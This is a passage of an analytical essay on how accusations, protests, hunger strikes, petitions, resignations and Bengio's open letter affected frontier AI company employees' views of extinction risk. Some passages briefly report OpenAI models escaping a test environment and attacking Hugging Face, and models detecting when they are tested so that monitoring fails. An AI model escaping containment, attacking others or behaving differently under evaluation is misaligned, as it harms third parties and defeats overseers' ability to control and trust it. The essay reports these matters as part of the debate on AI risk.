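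When a reader objected to Carlsmith taking shares in Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the shares create a real conflict of interest. Carlsmith planned to accept them anyway for now, partly to donate and partly for personal reasons such as security and perhaps raising children. Carlsmith also promised to try to admit it and leave if the job proved to be a mistake, but thought leaving for better work elsewhere was more likely. Carlsmith gives no probability that the decision is wrong, so it is harder to challenge than Thomas's estimate.

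### An angrier reply from OpenAI

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also replied under Soares's essay. By then the argument about the word "evil" had turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. One participant hinted that Eichmann's careerism reminded them of something, and later confirmed they meant people at AI companies.

Barak, much of whose extended family was murdered in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. He doubted that stigma would be effective and said the thread did not make him want to interact with people who held such views. Someone who quoted an earlier version of the comment said he had called being ostracised by them "a nice bonus". He removed the sarcasm after that person objected, but did not change the point.

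He also said that he took the risk from AI very seriously, and that this was why he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He had ordered Soares's forthcoming book, he said. The insult seems to have made him less willing to talk to certain people, as Ngo had predicted in 2023, but nothing he wrote suggests it made him less worried about AI. Soares had tried to keep the discussion away from whether AI staff are evil because he expected that question to start a fight.

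### What happened to Thomas's view of the risk

Thomas rejected the word "evil" but accepted "negligent" for many people in the industry, and he volunteered that there was a substantial chance his own work was doing immense harm. His opinion of his job seems to have changed little. In 2024 he thought that working at Anthropic would probably reduce existential risk, and he still thought so when he replied to Miller. Later in 2025 he was still asking whether the company's failings were bad enough to make his contribution net negative, and he wanted outside critics to help him find out.

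He shows no sign of hardening here, but he gave no percentage in 2024 to compare with the later 25%, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. He was also unlikely to harden. He had worked on alignment before he joined Anthropic, and had already offered to talk to people who were confident he was wrong to work there. Miller's comment did not single him out, and he chose to answer it on a forum where many people share his fear of AI. A researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary would probably never have read the comment.

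## Protests outside company offices

Protesters outside an office can reach employees who never read forums like the one where Drake Thomas answered an accusation. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind's offices in London.

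### Two hunger strikes with different demands

In a statement reprinted in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's "management, directors and employees" to "immediately stop their reckless actions". He also wanted them to repair the harm they had done and do everything in their power to end the race to AGI. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting.

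The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists Reichstadter's three demands. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and he wanted Amodei to explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter planned to fast until Amodei agreed to see him.

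Reichstadter accused everyone who worked at Anthropic of being "reckless," a charge of negligence. He also retold the biblical story of Sodom, in which God agrees to spare the city if Abraham can find ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. He allowed that some good people might work there but suggested they were rare.

Morgan (2026) reports in *Inside the AI resistance* that he stopped after 30 days without hearing from Anthropic. In his closing statement he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race", which he said corrupt governments were protecting. The word "malignant" condemns the people involved more than "reckless" would, since a person can be reckless without meaning any harm.

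Trazzi also appealed to DeepMind's management, directors and employees, and warned of extinction. But his concrete request was for Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Within about a week Trazzi fainted, and he ended the fast on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had flown in from Amsterdam to join him, continued for a while.

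Trazzi was asking for much less than Reichstadter. Hassabis could have made the promise without stopping any work, as long as at least one rival refused. In an online argument about the strikes, one participant thought the demand was very smart, because DeepMind would lose almost nothing by agreeing and the campaign would get a lot of publicity. Mikhail Samin, the critic of Anthropic, replied that the promise would do little except make DeepMind's position known, since the other companies would not all stop unless governments made them.

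Samin also argued that a hunger strike is a tool for making its target look like a villain who would rather let a person suffer than give in. Trazzi answered that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain. Another reader asked whether any protest against causing human extinction could avoid implying that the people responsible were villains. Samin thought that other protests could at least focus on a bad decision. An employee who walks past a hunger striker may feel accused even if the striker's sign is politely worded.

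Before he began his own hunger strike, Trazzi explained why Anthropic was a good place for Reichstadter's, even though he considered the company more careful than its rivals. He thought a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more debate inside Anthropic than at OpenAI, because many Anthropic employees cared about safety, and that Anthropic's leaders were much more likely to agree to a meeting. Scott Alexander had feared that shame would hurt such companies most, but Trazzi saw their sensitivity to it as a reason to protest there.

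### The marches of 2026

People worried about extinction had mostly tried to influence AI companies from the inside, often by working for them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how some turned to protests and hunger strikes to win over the public. Trazzi became an organiser of Stop the AI Race, a protest group that extended the demand he had made in London to other companies.

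Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. They wanted each company to commit publicly to a pause if the other leading companies paused too. Futurism described the demand to Amodei as a public commitment to pause and left out the condition. An employee who read only that report would have thought the protesters wanted Anthropic to stop alone, which is a much easier demand to reject.

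The group marched again on 11 July, this time from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Beforehand, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups (*Michaël Trazzi's quick takes*). Hunter's photograph in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026) shows the marchers crossing a bridge behind a "Stop the AI race" banner. They again demanded that the chief executives promise to stop developing more powerful models if every other major company, and China, did the same.

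The writer Robin Sloan joined the march but would have stayed away from one against AI in general. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) praises the organisers for having an objective that the companies could conceivably meet, and describes the crowd, which included a marching band, as "goofy and polite". Trazzi quoted Alexander's prediction that about half the marchers would come from the safety community and half from groups with other complaints, such as opposition to data centres. An employee watching the march could have seen people protesting about extinction risk, electricity use and job losses in the same crowd, so it is hard to attribute any reaction to the extinction message.

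On 14 August, demonstrators visited OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, as part of a national campaign against the expansion of AI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* that they entered the lobby with balloons, wearing hot pink "AI agent" vests, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". They mocked the company rather than the staff in the building, who at most watched.

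By autumn many protesters were appealing to governments. On 17 September, a Stop the AI Race rally took place outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October, about two dozen people gathered at OpenAI's office in the city. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that this was one of many rallies that a nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised in 50 American cities and college campuses. The protesters wanted a pause in development so that Congress and the public could set rules. One sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", a criticism of the companies' power that could appeal even to people who think extinction is a fantasy.

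Trazzi also announced a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, after Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for governments to help control the pace of AI development. The marchers wanted the mayor and the city's supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause in San Francisco. They asked AI company employees to join them, treating them as people who might already agree, whereas Reichstadter had told employees to stop what they were doing.

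### Arrests and another hunger strike at Anthropic

Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public brought other opponents. On 9 November, members of three activist groups, including Climate Defenders and Planet Over Profit, protested at its New York offices against AI billionaires and the coming sale. About a dozen entered the lobby and another dozen or two stayed outside, according to *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026).

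More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported around 100 protesters in the rain. Some of them blocked the front doors. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, saw at least four protesters in handcuffs, and Reichstadter was among those arrested. Police then formed a wall in front of the entrance.

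KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) describes protesters' varied worries, including a financial bubble and companies using models they can't control to do their research. Some protesters called on Anthropic and its rivals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. David Krueger, whose fellow students had once mocked the idea of extinction, gave a speech. The demands were directed at the companies, but blocking a door mostly affects the people who need to use it, who may include receptionists and cleaners as well as researchers.

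Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could meet two of them, either by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products or by halting its AI work and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two others, by ratifying a treaty or by using executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement in the United States.

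Callender's other four conditions for ending his fast don't require anyone to give in. He would stop if his health fell below limits he had set, if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that several more people sat with him around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, when Pho (2026) wrote in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that few safety advocates are open to drastic measures, despite how urgent they say the danger is.

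### How employees reacted

There is little published evidence of how employees reacted, and much of it comes from the protesters. During his strike, Trazzi wrote that all kinds of people in the street had supported him, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony. A few months later, he announced a documentary in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* and again mentioned support from DeepMind employees.

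A participant in the online argument reported that Trazzi had written on Twitter about conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, the only researcher named. Silver had led the company's work on AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, and was said to be "vaguely sympathetic". It is unclear from this secondhand report whether he agreed with Trazzi about extinction or about a pause, or just felt sorry for a man on hunger strike.

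Samin doubted that the strike had changed any of these employees' minds. Samin wrote that some people at DeepMind were already more pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky. They would sympathise with the strikers, but might not do anything differently at work. However, Samin could imagine the strike giving them a reason to raise the subject with colleagues.

The employees who stop to talk to a protester are also a very biased sample of the company's staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work in a building and 100 of them are seriously worried about extinction. If one in ten of the worried employees stops to talk, and one in 300 of the others does, the protester meets 10 worried people and 3 who aren't. More than three quarters of the people he talks to are worried, compared with a tenth of the staff. Anyone whose view had hardened would probably walk past.

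Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a 2026 protest outside OpenAI about military AI and surveillance. A handful of people the reporter assumed were employees went in and out "studiously avoiding eye contact". They evidently didn't want to talk at that moment, but this doesn't show they disapproved of the protest, since people also avoid eye contact with strangers collecting for charities they approve of. The protest was not about extinction, so the scene is no evidence of what they thought about that.

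Former employees have joined the protesters more openly. Tech Newsday mentions former AI lab employees among the marchers in March, and KQED reported that Jacob Coxon was in the November crowd outside Anthropic. Coxon had resigned from the company in September, so the November protest can't have caused his resignation.

Thomas and Boaz Barak had replied to their accusers at length, and under their own names, below Soares's essay. An employee passing a protest on the way to a meeting has much less chance to explain that they accept a serious risk of extinction but think their own job reduces it. Protests may therefore seem to divide people into supporters and opponents, even though many of the employees walking past hold views closer to Thomas's.

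### Corporate silence

Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded publicly to the 2025 hunger strikes, according to Morgan. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked about Callender's strike.

The companies had tactical reasons to keep quiet. One person who had discussed the London strike with Trazzi beforehand argued that DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. If he wasn't, the threat was empty, and if he was, giving in would presumably encourage others to try the same thing. Trazzi did hope to inspire more people to protest, and Sheremet soon joined him. Even a chief executive who shared all the strikers' fears might refuse to meet them for this reason.

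Anthropic's silence is also poor evidence that it rejects the risk, because the company had already acknowledged much of that risk elsewhere. TechSpot points out that in the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic had warned investors of much the same danger that Callender wanted it to describe to customers on a label. The company had also acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control.

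Those warnings did annoy some people in the industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic said its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Davis reports that many prominent accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, then signed a statement calling the company disingenuous about safety. They were objecting to how a frontier company talks about risk, and the company had not called them reckless or evil, so protesters are not to blame for all the hostility towards talk of extinction.

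### The lockdown at OpenAI

Stop AI, which Reichstadter co-founded with Sam Kirchner, had been blockading OpenAI since well before the hunger strikes. Its members blocked entrances and chained doors shut. The group was committed to nonviolence, but it also chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Some members faced trial for the blockades, and in November 2025 an investigator walked on stage at a public event to serve Altman with a subpoena on their behalf. The group hoped the trial would be the first at which a jury heard about the threat of extinction.

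That autumn the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted to talk less about extinction. He felt morally obliged to warn people but thought those who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, walked out of a planning meeting in November. He later came back to ask for access to the group's money and hit Yakko several times in the head after being refused. Kirchner said "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", according to Yakko.

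Kirchner apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared. A member of the group called the police to say he might be a threat to people working at AI companies, and on 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Members of Stop AI said they knew of no specific threat. Three months later Kirchner, who was 27, was still missing.

Stop AI published an account of what had happened and repeated its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI, a separate group whose code of conduct forbids violence and breaking the law, condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had no affiliation with him. At its last public event of the year, a vigil at City Hall, Stop AI prayed for the people who work at AI companies. "We think their lives are sacred and important too," a speaker said, adding that the group deeply disagreed with their choice of work.

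In Morgan's account, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, blamed the language of risk most bluntly. Ellen, who had also complained about 80,000 Hours' job listings, wrote, "Stop with the 'AGI may kill us all by 2027' shit please." Ellen was worried about what such talk does to activists. Kirchner's friends gave this worry some support, saying he had been under great stress and consumed by the thought of AI harming his sister. But he had quarrelled with Stop AI while it was toning its language down, and nobody knows what he was thinking when he left.

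The lockdown makes it harder to judge how blame affects OpenAI's staff. An employee who became more hostile to safety advocates that month might have been angry at being called a danger to humanity, afraid of being attacked at work, or distrustful of the movement because of its most alarming member. Any of these reactions could make employees less willing to listen to the arguments about extinction, but only the anger would be a response to the accusation.

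### Statements about a pause

The organisers of the March protest claimed some progress with Hassabis, writing in their invitation that he had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. This had been the main demand of the London hunger strike four months earlier, and it is the closest any of the accused came to meeting the protesters' demands. But Trazzi had chosen the demand partly because it fitted what Hassabis had already said about safety, so Hassabis may have held this view before the hunger strike. He could also be open to a pause without thinking that extinction has become more likely.

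According to the same invitation, Anthropic had quietly dropped its commitment in February to pause if its AI became too dangerous. By July the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, had published a post, quoted by Sloan, saying that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Trazzi was not satisfied, because the post stated an expectation rather than a commitment. Anyone who credits the protests with the July statement would also have to explain why the company weakened its promises in February, five months after Reichstadter's strike. Competition and politics could explain either change.

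These are also statements by companies and their leaders, who have to consider investors and regulators. Ordinary employees have left much less of a record. Trazzi's accounts of the DeepMind staff he met describe sympathy and support, but not anyone who had dismissed the risk and came to believe in it. There is also no documented case from these protests of an employee who took the risk seriously but dismissed it after seeing a hunger striker.

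Protests would offer a fairly good opportunity to test properly for hardening, because they happen at a known place and time. A survey could compare staff who saw the striker with staff in another city who didn't, though the second group might hear about the protest from colleagues. The survey would still reveal more than the conversations at the door, because it would include people who walked past without stopping.

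## Resignations and Bengio's call to leave

Employees who walked past the protesters left little record of what they thought. But in July 2026 more than a thousand people at frontier companies signed a public warning, and by September researchers who had just quit were making some of the accusations.

### The July petition

On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

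The public had just learned that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. That incident probably attracted more signatures than any accusation did.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, copied on the first day. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith and Boaz Barak all signed. Barak had found a comparison between AI staff and Eichmann abhorrent a year earlier, but he was still willing to warn the public about AI.

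In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reprinted Andrew Trask's estimate of how many people at each company had signed by that evening. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. This could be because people who fear AI often choose to work at Anthropic, but the staff also had the example of Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, who signed. The figure for Google DeepMind may be slightly too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of Google.

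Signing took little courage, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape its language. The text also avoids the word "extinction". Mowshowitz thought this was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares called it soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, someone would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might make possible.

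Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody would quit unilaterally. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Geoff Penington used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. But another OpenAI signatory, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping AI and, addressing accelerationist followers, promised to fight any permanent pause.

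The signatories argued that competition stops any one company from slowing down. This is the replaceability argument applied to whole companies, since rivals would do the work of any firm that stopped. People usually offer that argument as a reason to carry on. The signatories also asked for an agreement binding competing companies, which would make the argument obsolete because a company could no longer say its rivals would do the work anyway.

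### Two departures from Anthropic

On 8 September, six weeks after signing, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon said little against individual colleagues. In his account, people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel obliged to build the technology themselves despite the danger. He asked other researchers to reconsider their work, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his suggestion that they use the moment "to call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

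Critics pointed out that Coxon, who was 27, had only recently joined Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months, while some critics said six weeks. He left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's technology is. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. At times he saw "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Models had also become harder to monitor, since they can often detect when they are being tested. Coxon's statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" is therefore a judgement about taking part in the race at all, rather than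 a report of a broken rule. His colleagues could accept everything he had observed without agreeing with that judgement.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon's posts, which only prompted him to explain his departure sooner. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. He also thought that even holding progress to its present pace could be a win. Two obstacles to this were a lack of political will and antitrust law, which might punish companies for agreeing to restrain themselves.

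Benton doubted that the political will would appear while outsiders couldn't see what happens inside the companies. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton then joined METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. Employees there can work on this problem without making any company's models more powerful.

Benton wrote that many former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building and want to do what is right for the world. Coxon gave a gloomier description in a statement to *Time* that Bengio later quoted, saying there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work. He said people accept that the race is happening, keep their heads down and try to make their own part of it safe, even if they see a decent chance that everything spirals out of control.

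Someone in that state believes the arguments about extinction but no longer expects their own choices to make much difference. More warnings about the danger are unlikely to move them, because they need a reason to think that acting would help. Coxon had some hope that it could. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) reported that he thought the attack on Hugging Face could make the companies more willing to cooperate on pace.

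### What serving staff agreed with

Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the frontier companies since 2023. Unlike the earlier ones, this one drew support from current employees within hours.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The post as reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that he was agreeing with one message, in which Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Headlines, though, presented the post as support for Coxon's whole case. Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's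 claim that it was acting irresponsibly.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, called Coxon's thread well worth reading. He said developers keep building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise build it. He wrote that nobody can reliably make AI systems behave as intended, and that the plan, to the extent there is one, is for AIs to become good enough at alignment to align their successors. He stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

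Marks also reported that more senior employees tend to be more worried. This counts against the idea that money alone explains complacency in the industry, because senior staff usually own the most shares. But it is only one person's impression, and the longest-serving people at Anthropic may have joined because they were worried.

Other replies were similar. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace terrifying and thought humanity would need luck. Drake Thomas, who in 2025 had put the chance that his work at Anthropic was a horrible mistake at one in four, now wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. He was answering people who suspected a marketing trick, and insisted that he and his colleagues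 were simply scared.

The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought the industry needed to slow down. Dean Ball, who runs a strategy team at OpenAI, wrote that humans could lose control "if we do not act", in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

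Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026). The day before, Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to control its pace, but he wrote that this did not mean halting training. Paddo concludes that Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but disagree about who should decide how to respond. Coxon did not want a private company to decide, whereas in Amodei's essay, Anthropic sets its own pace while outside evaluators watch.

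### Did anyone change their mind?

Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they already held once they see others do it. Suppose ten employees all think their company is endangering the world. One will say so unprompted, a second will speak if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on. A single post is then enough to get all ten to speak. But if the second employee is on holiday, only the first speaks, even though all ten hold the same beliefs as before.

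Public statements are therefore a poor measure of belief. This also weakens claims about hardening, since employees who go quiet after an attack may believe just what they did before. Coxon's resignation probably changed the public statements of Hubinger, Marks and Amodei more than their beliefs. All three had shown much of their concern in July by signing the petition, and Benton writes that Hubinger had worked on these dangers for almost a decade.

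It also showed them that being candid could draw criticism. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's share sale. Zeteo's writers asked Wang about "personal" responsibility for the mess, and doubted that Thomas and his colleagues would give up their shares. An employee reading this might decide that admitting the danger only invites a harsher accusation. Advocates who want more staff to speak should worry about that, even if nobody's estimate of the risk falls.

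Everyone The Next Web quotes as rejecting the warning worked outside the frontier companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harms. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

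Anthropic's spokesperson told CNBC that the company's models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That contradicts Coxon's charge of irresponsibility but not his description of the risk. No serving researcher seems to have argued publicly that the risk was imaginary. Some probably think so, since Coxon said that staff at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes. But they had little reason to say so in a week when more than 100 million people had seen his post. Any who became more dismissive because of the post would have been easy to miss.

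### Bengio's letter

On 8 October, a month after Coxon's resignation, Yoshua Bengio published his open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He began with his own part in creating the danger, writing that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he "couldn't face" the idea that his life's work could do harm. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he could no longer tell himself this, because he realised that the field was much closer than he had assumed to powerful systems that nobody knows how to control.

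He then told readers that he was not judging those who stay at frontier companies, and asked them to think honestly about whether their own work is helping bring humanity closer to disaster. Yoshua Bengio's website presents the letter just as gently, as an invitation to employees to ask themselves whether their work leads to a safer future. But the letter also contains a blunt instruction: "If you truly prioritize safety, it is time for you to leave".

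Bengio's call to leave is hard to separate from a judgement of those who stay. If everyone who truly puts safety first should now leave, a researcher who has read the letter and stays is either making a mistake or doesn't put safety first. Hubinger and Marks would reject both descriptions. Bengio's disclaimer is probably sincere, and it makes the letter far milder than calling someone evil, but readers who stay could reasonably feel that he doubts their motives or their reasoning.

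Bengio also criticized the chief executives. Two weeks earlier, he, Altman and Amodei had all addressed the UN Security Council, and he found their speeches very similar to his own. In response to Altman's phrase "We have a choice in front of us", he said the chief executives do not act like leaders who believe they have a choice.

### How far to trust a confession

Bengio's letter is one of the clearest admissions of motivated reasoning by a leading AI scientist. It was hard for him to write, since few people enjoy admitting that they deceived themselves about their life's work. The objection about whales' brains that David Krueger remembers is also consistent with motivated reasoning, since it is a weak argument for such a strong scientist to make.

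But Bengio was writing almost four years after ChatGPT, and he was writing to persuade others. His story encourages employees to see themselves as he was before he changed his mind, and it would be less persuasive if he had simply made an honest mistake. Someone who now finds the danger obvious may also struggle to remember why it once seemed remote, and conclude that they must have been avoiding the truth.

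An honest forecasting error could have produced much the same history. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 5% chance of AI surpassing people within 20 years, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is 1%. If the researcher raises the 5% to 50% after seeing ChatGPT, the overall risk rises to 10%, even though they think such an AI would be no more dangerous than before. Motivated reasoning may still have kept the 5% estimate too low. To find out, one would want to know what similar experts without careers in AI had expected, which Bengio can't learn from his own memory.

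Bengio had earlier given the same cause for his change of mind. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announced his nonprofit, he wrote that he took a new scientific direction in 2023 after recognising how quickly private companies were moving towards AGI. He said that love for his children, and for all children, is what really moves him. In the 2026 letter, he likewise wrote that he could not bear to leave their future to chance. His explanation of what changed his mind has stayed fairly stable, which makes it more credible than his explanation of why he had resisted for so long.

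Neither of his accounts credits anyone who blamed him. Colleagues had warned him for years without success before a product convinced him. Their warnings may still have helped by giving him a ready explanation of why rapid progress was dangerous, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened. But they had mostly told him that AI could be dangerous, not that he was doing wrong. His history is therefore a good example of how a researcher can ignore an argument, but very limited evidence of how one reacts to an accusation.

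### Hinton's excuse

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He expressed some regret for his life's work but consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

Hinton used the replaceability argument without doubting the danger. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was a "not unreasonable" estimate. The argument reduces Hinton's responsibility for his past work, but an employee deciding whether to stay has to apply it to future work, both good and harmful. Leaving prevents little harm if a replacement would train the next model just as well, but staying also does little good if a replacement would do the same safety research just as well. Someone who thinks their capabilities work is replaceable should be able to explain why their influence on safety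 isn't.

One possible reason, according to Benton, is that the replacement may be less conscientious. That could matter a great deal in a job that involves deciding whether to report a worrying result, but hardly at all in one that mainly involves making training faster.

### Stay or leave

Bengio accepted that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. Fortune (2026) reported in January that many AI company leaders had told him they shared his concerns but believed they had to remain at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

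The events of the summer add to the case for staying. The petition made news because its signers were building the technology. When Coxon described what staff believe, Hubinger could confirm it with an authority no outsider has. If every worried employee had already left, Coxon's claims would have been much easier to dismiss.

Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit foundation the week Coxon resigned. He shared Coxon's fear of self-improving AI but drew a different conclusion about where to work. He wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, humanity will probably lose control of it for good, and that most people could die.

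Bengio answered that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He rejected each company's claim that it must arrive first because only it will use the technology morally. In his view, the United States, China and the companies are all unready to build such AI safely, and regulation will not arrive in time. He offered LawZero as an alternative, with no shareholders to satisfy and more than $200 million in new support from Canada and Germany. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you".

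Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero. It is a nonprofit, so he has less to gain than a company would, but he still has reason to think well of it. His argument also has a gap, because safety work at a frontier company can be far from sufficient and still be the most useful thing a particular researcher could do. To show that the researcher should leave, Bengio has to compare what they would achieve by staying with what they would achieve at LawZero, METR or somewhere else. The answer may differ between a specialist in monitoring the newest models and someone working on pretraining.

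The comparison also depends on how many others leave. If everyone at Anthropic who signed the July petition resigned together, the company would lose about a tenth of its staff, including its chief executive, and would almost certainly slow down. If only ten left, it could replace them within weeks and would have ten fewer people inside to press for caution. Bengio addressed his letter to a whole profession, but each reader has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Coxon's colleagues had described the same problem between companies, and his account of their fatalism suggests that many had stopped trying to solve it.

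No frontier company employee appears to have credited Bengio's letter with a decision to leave, or to have published a detailed reply to it. Only two months have passed, and people may take time to find another job and then leave without giving a reason. The timing of departures is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, six weeks after the letter. A researcher persuaded by the letter might have waited for the listing, while one who had never read it might leave once the shares were worth something. Finding out whether the letter influenced people would require asking those who left, and preferably those who stayed as well.

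## Surveys of AI researchers and experiments on moral reproach

No one seems to have surveyed the readers of Bengio's letter, but AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers about the danger of AI since 2016. Their answers mostly did not become more dismissive as the accusations intensified, at least up to October 2023, when the published results end. This suggests that blame did not make the profession as a whole more resistant to the warnings.

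### Three rounds of the same survey

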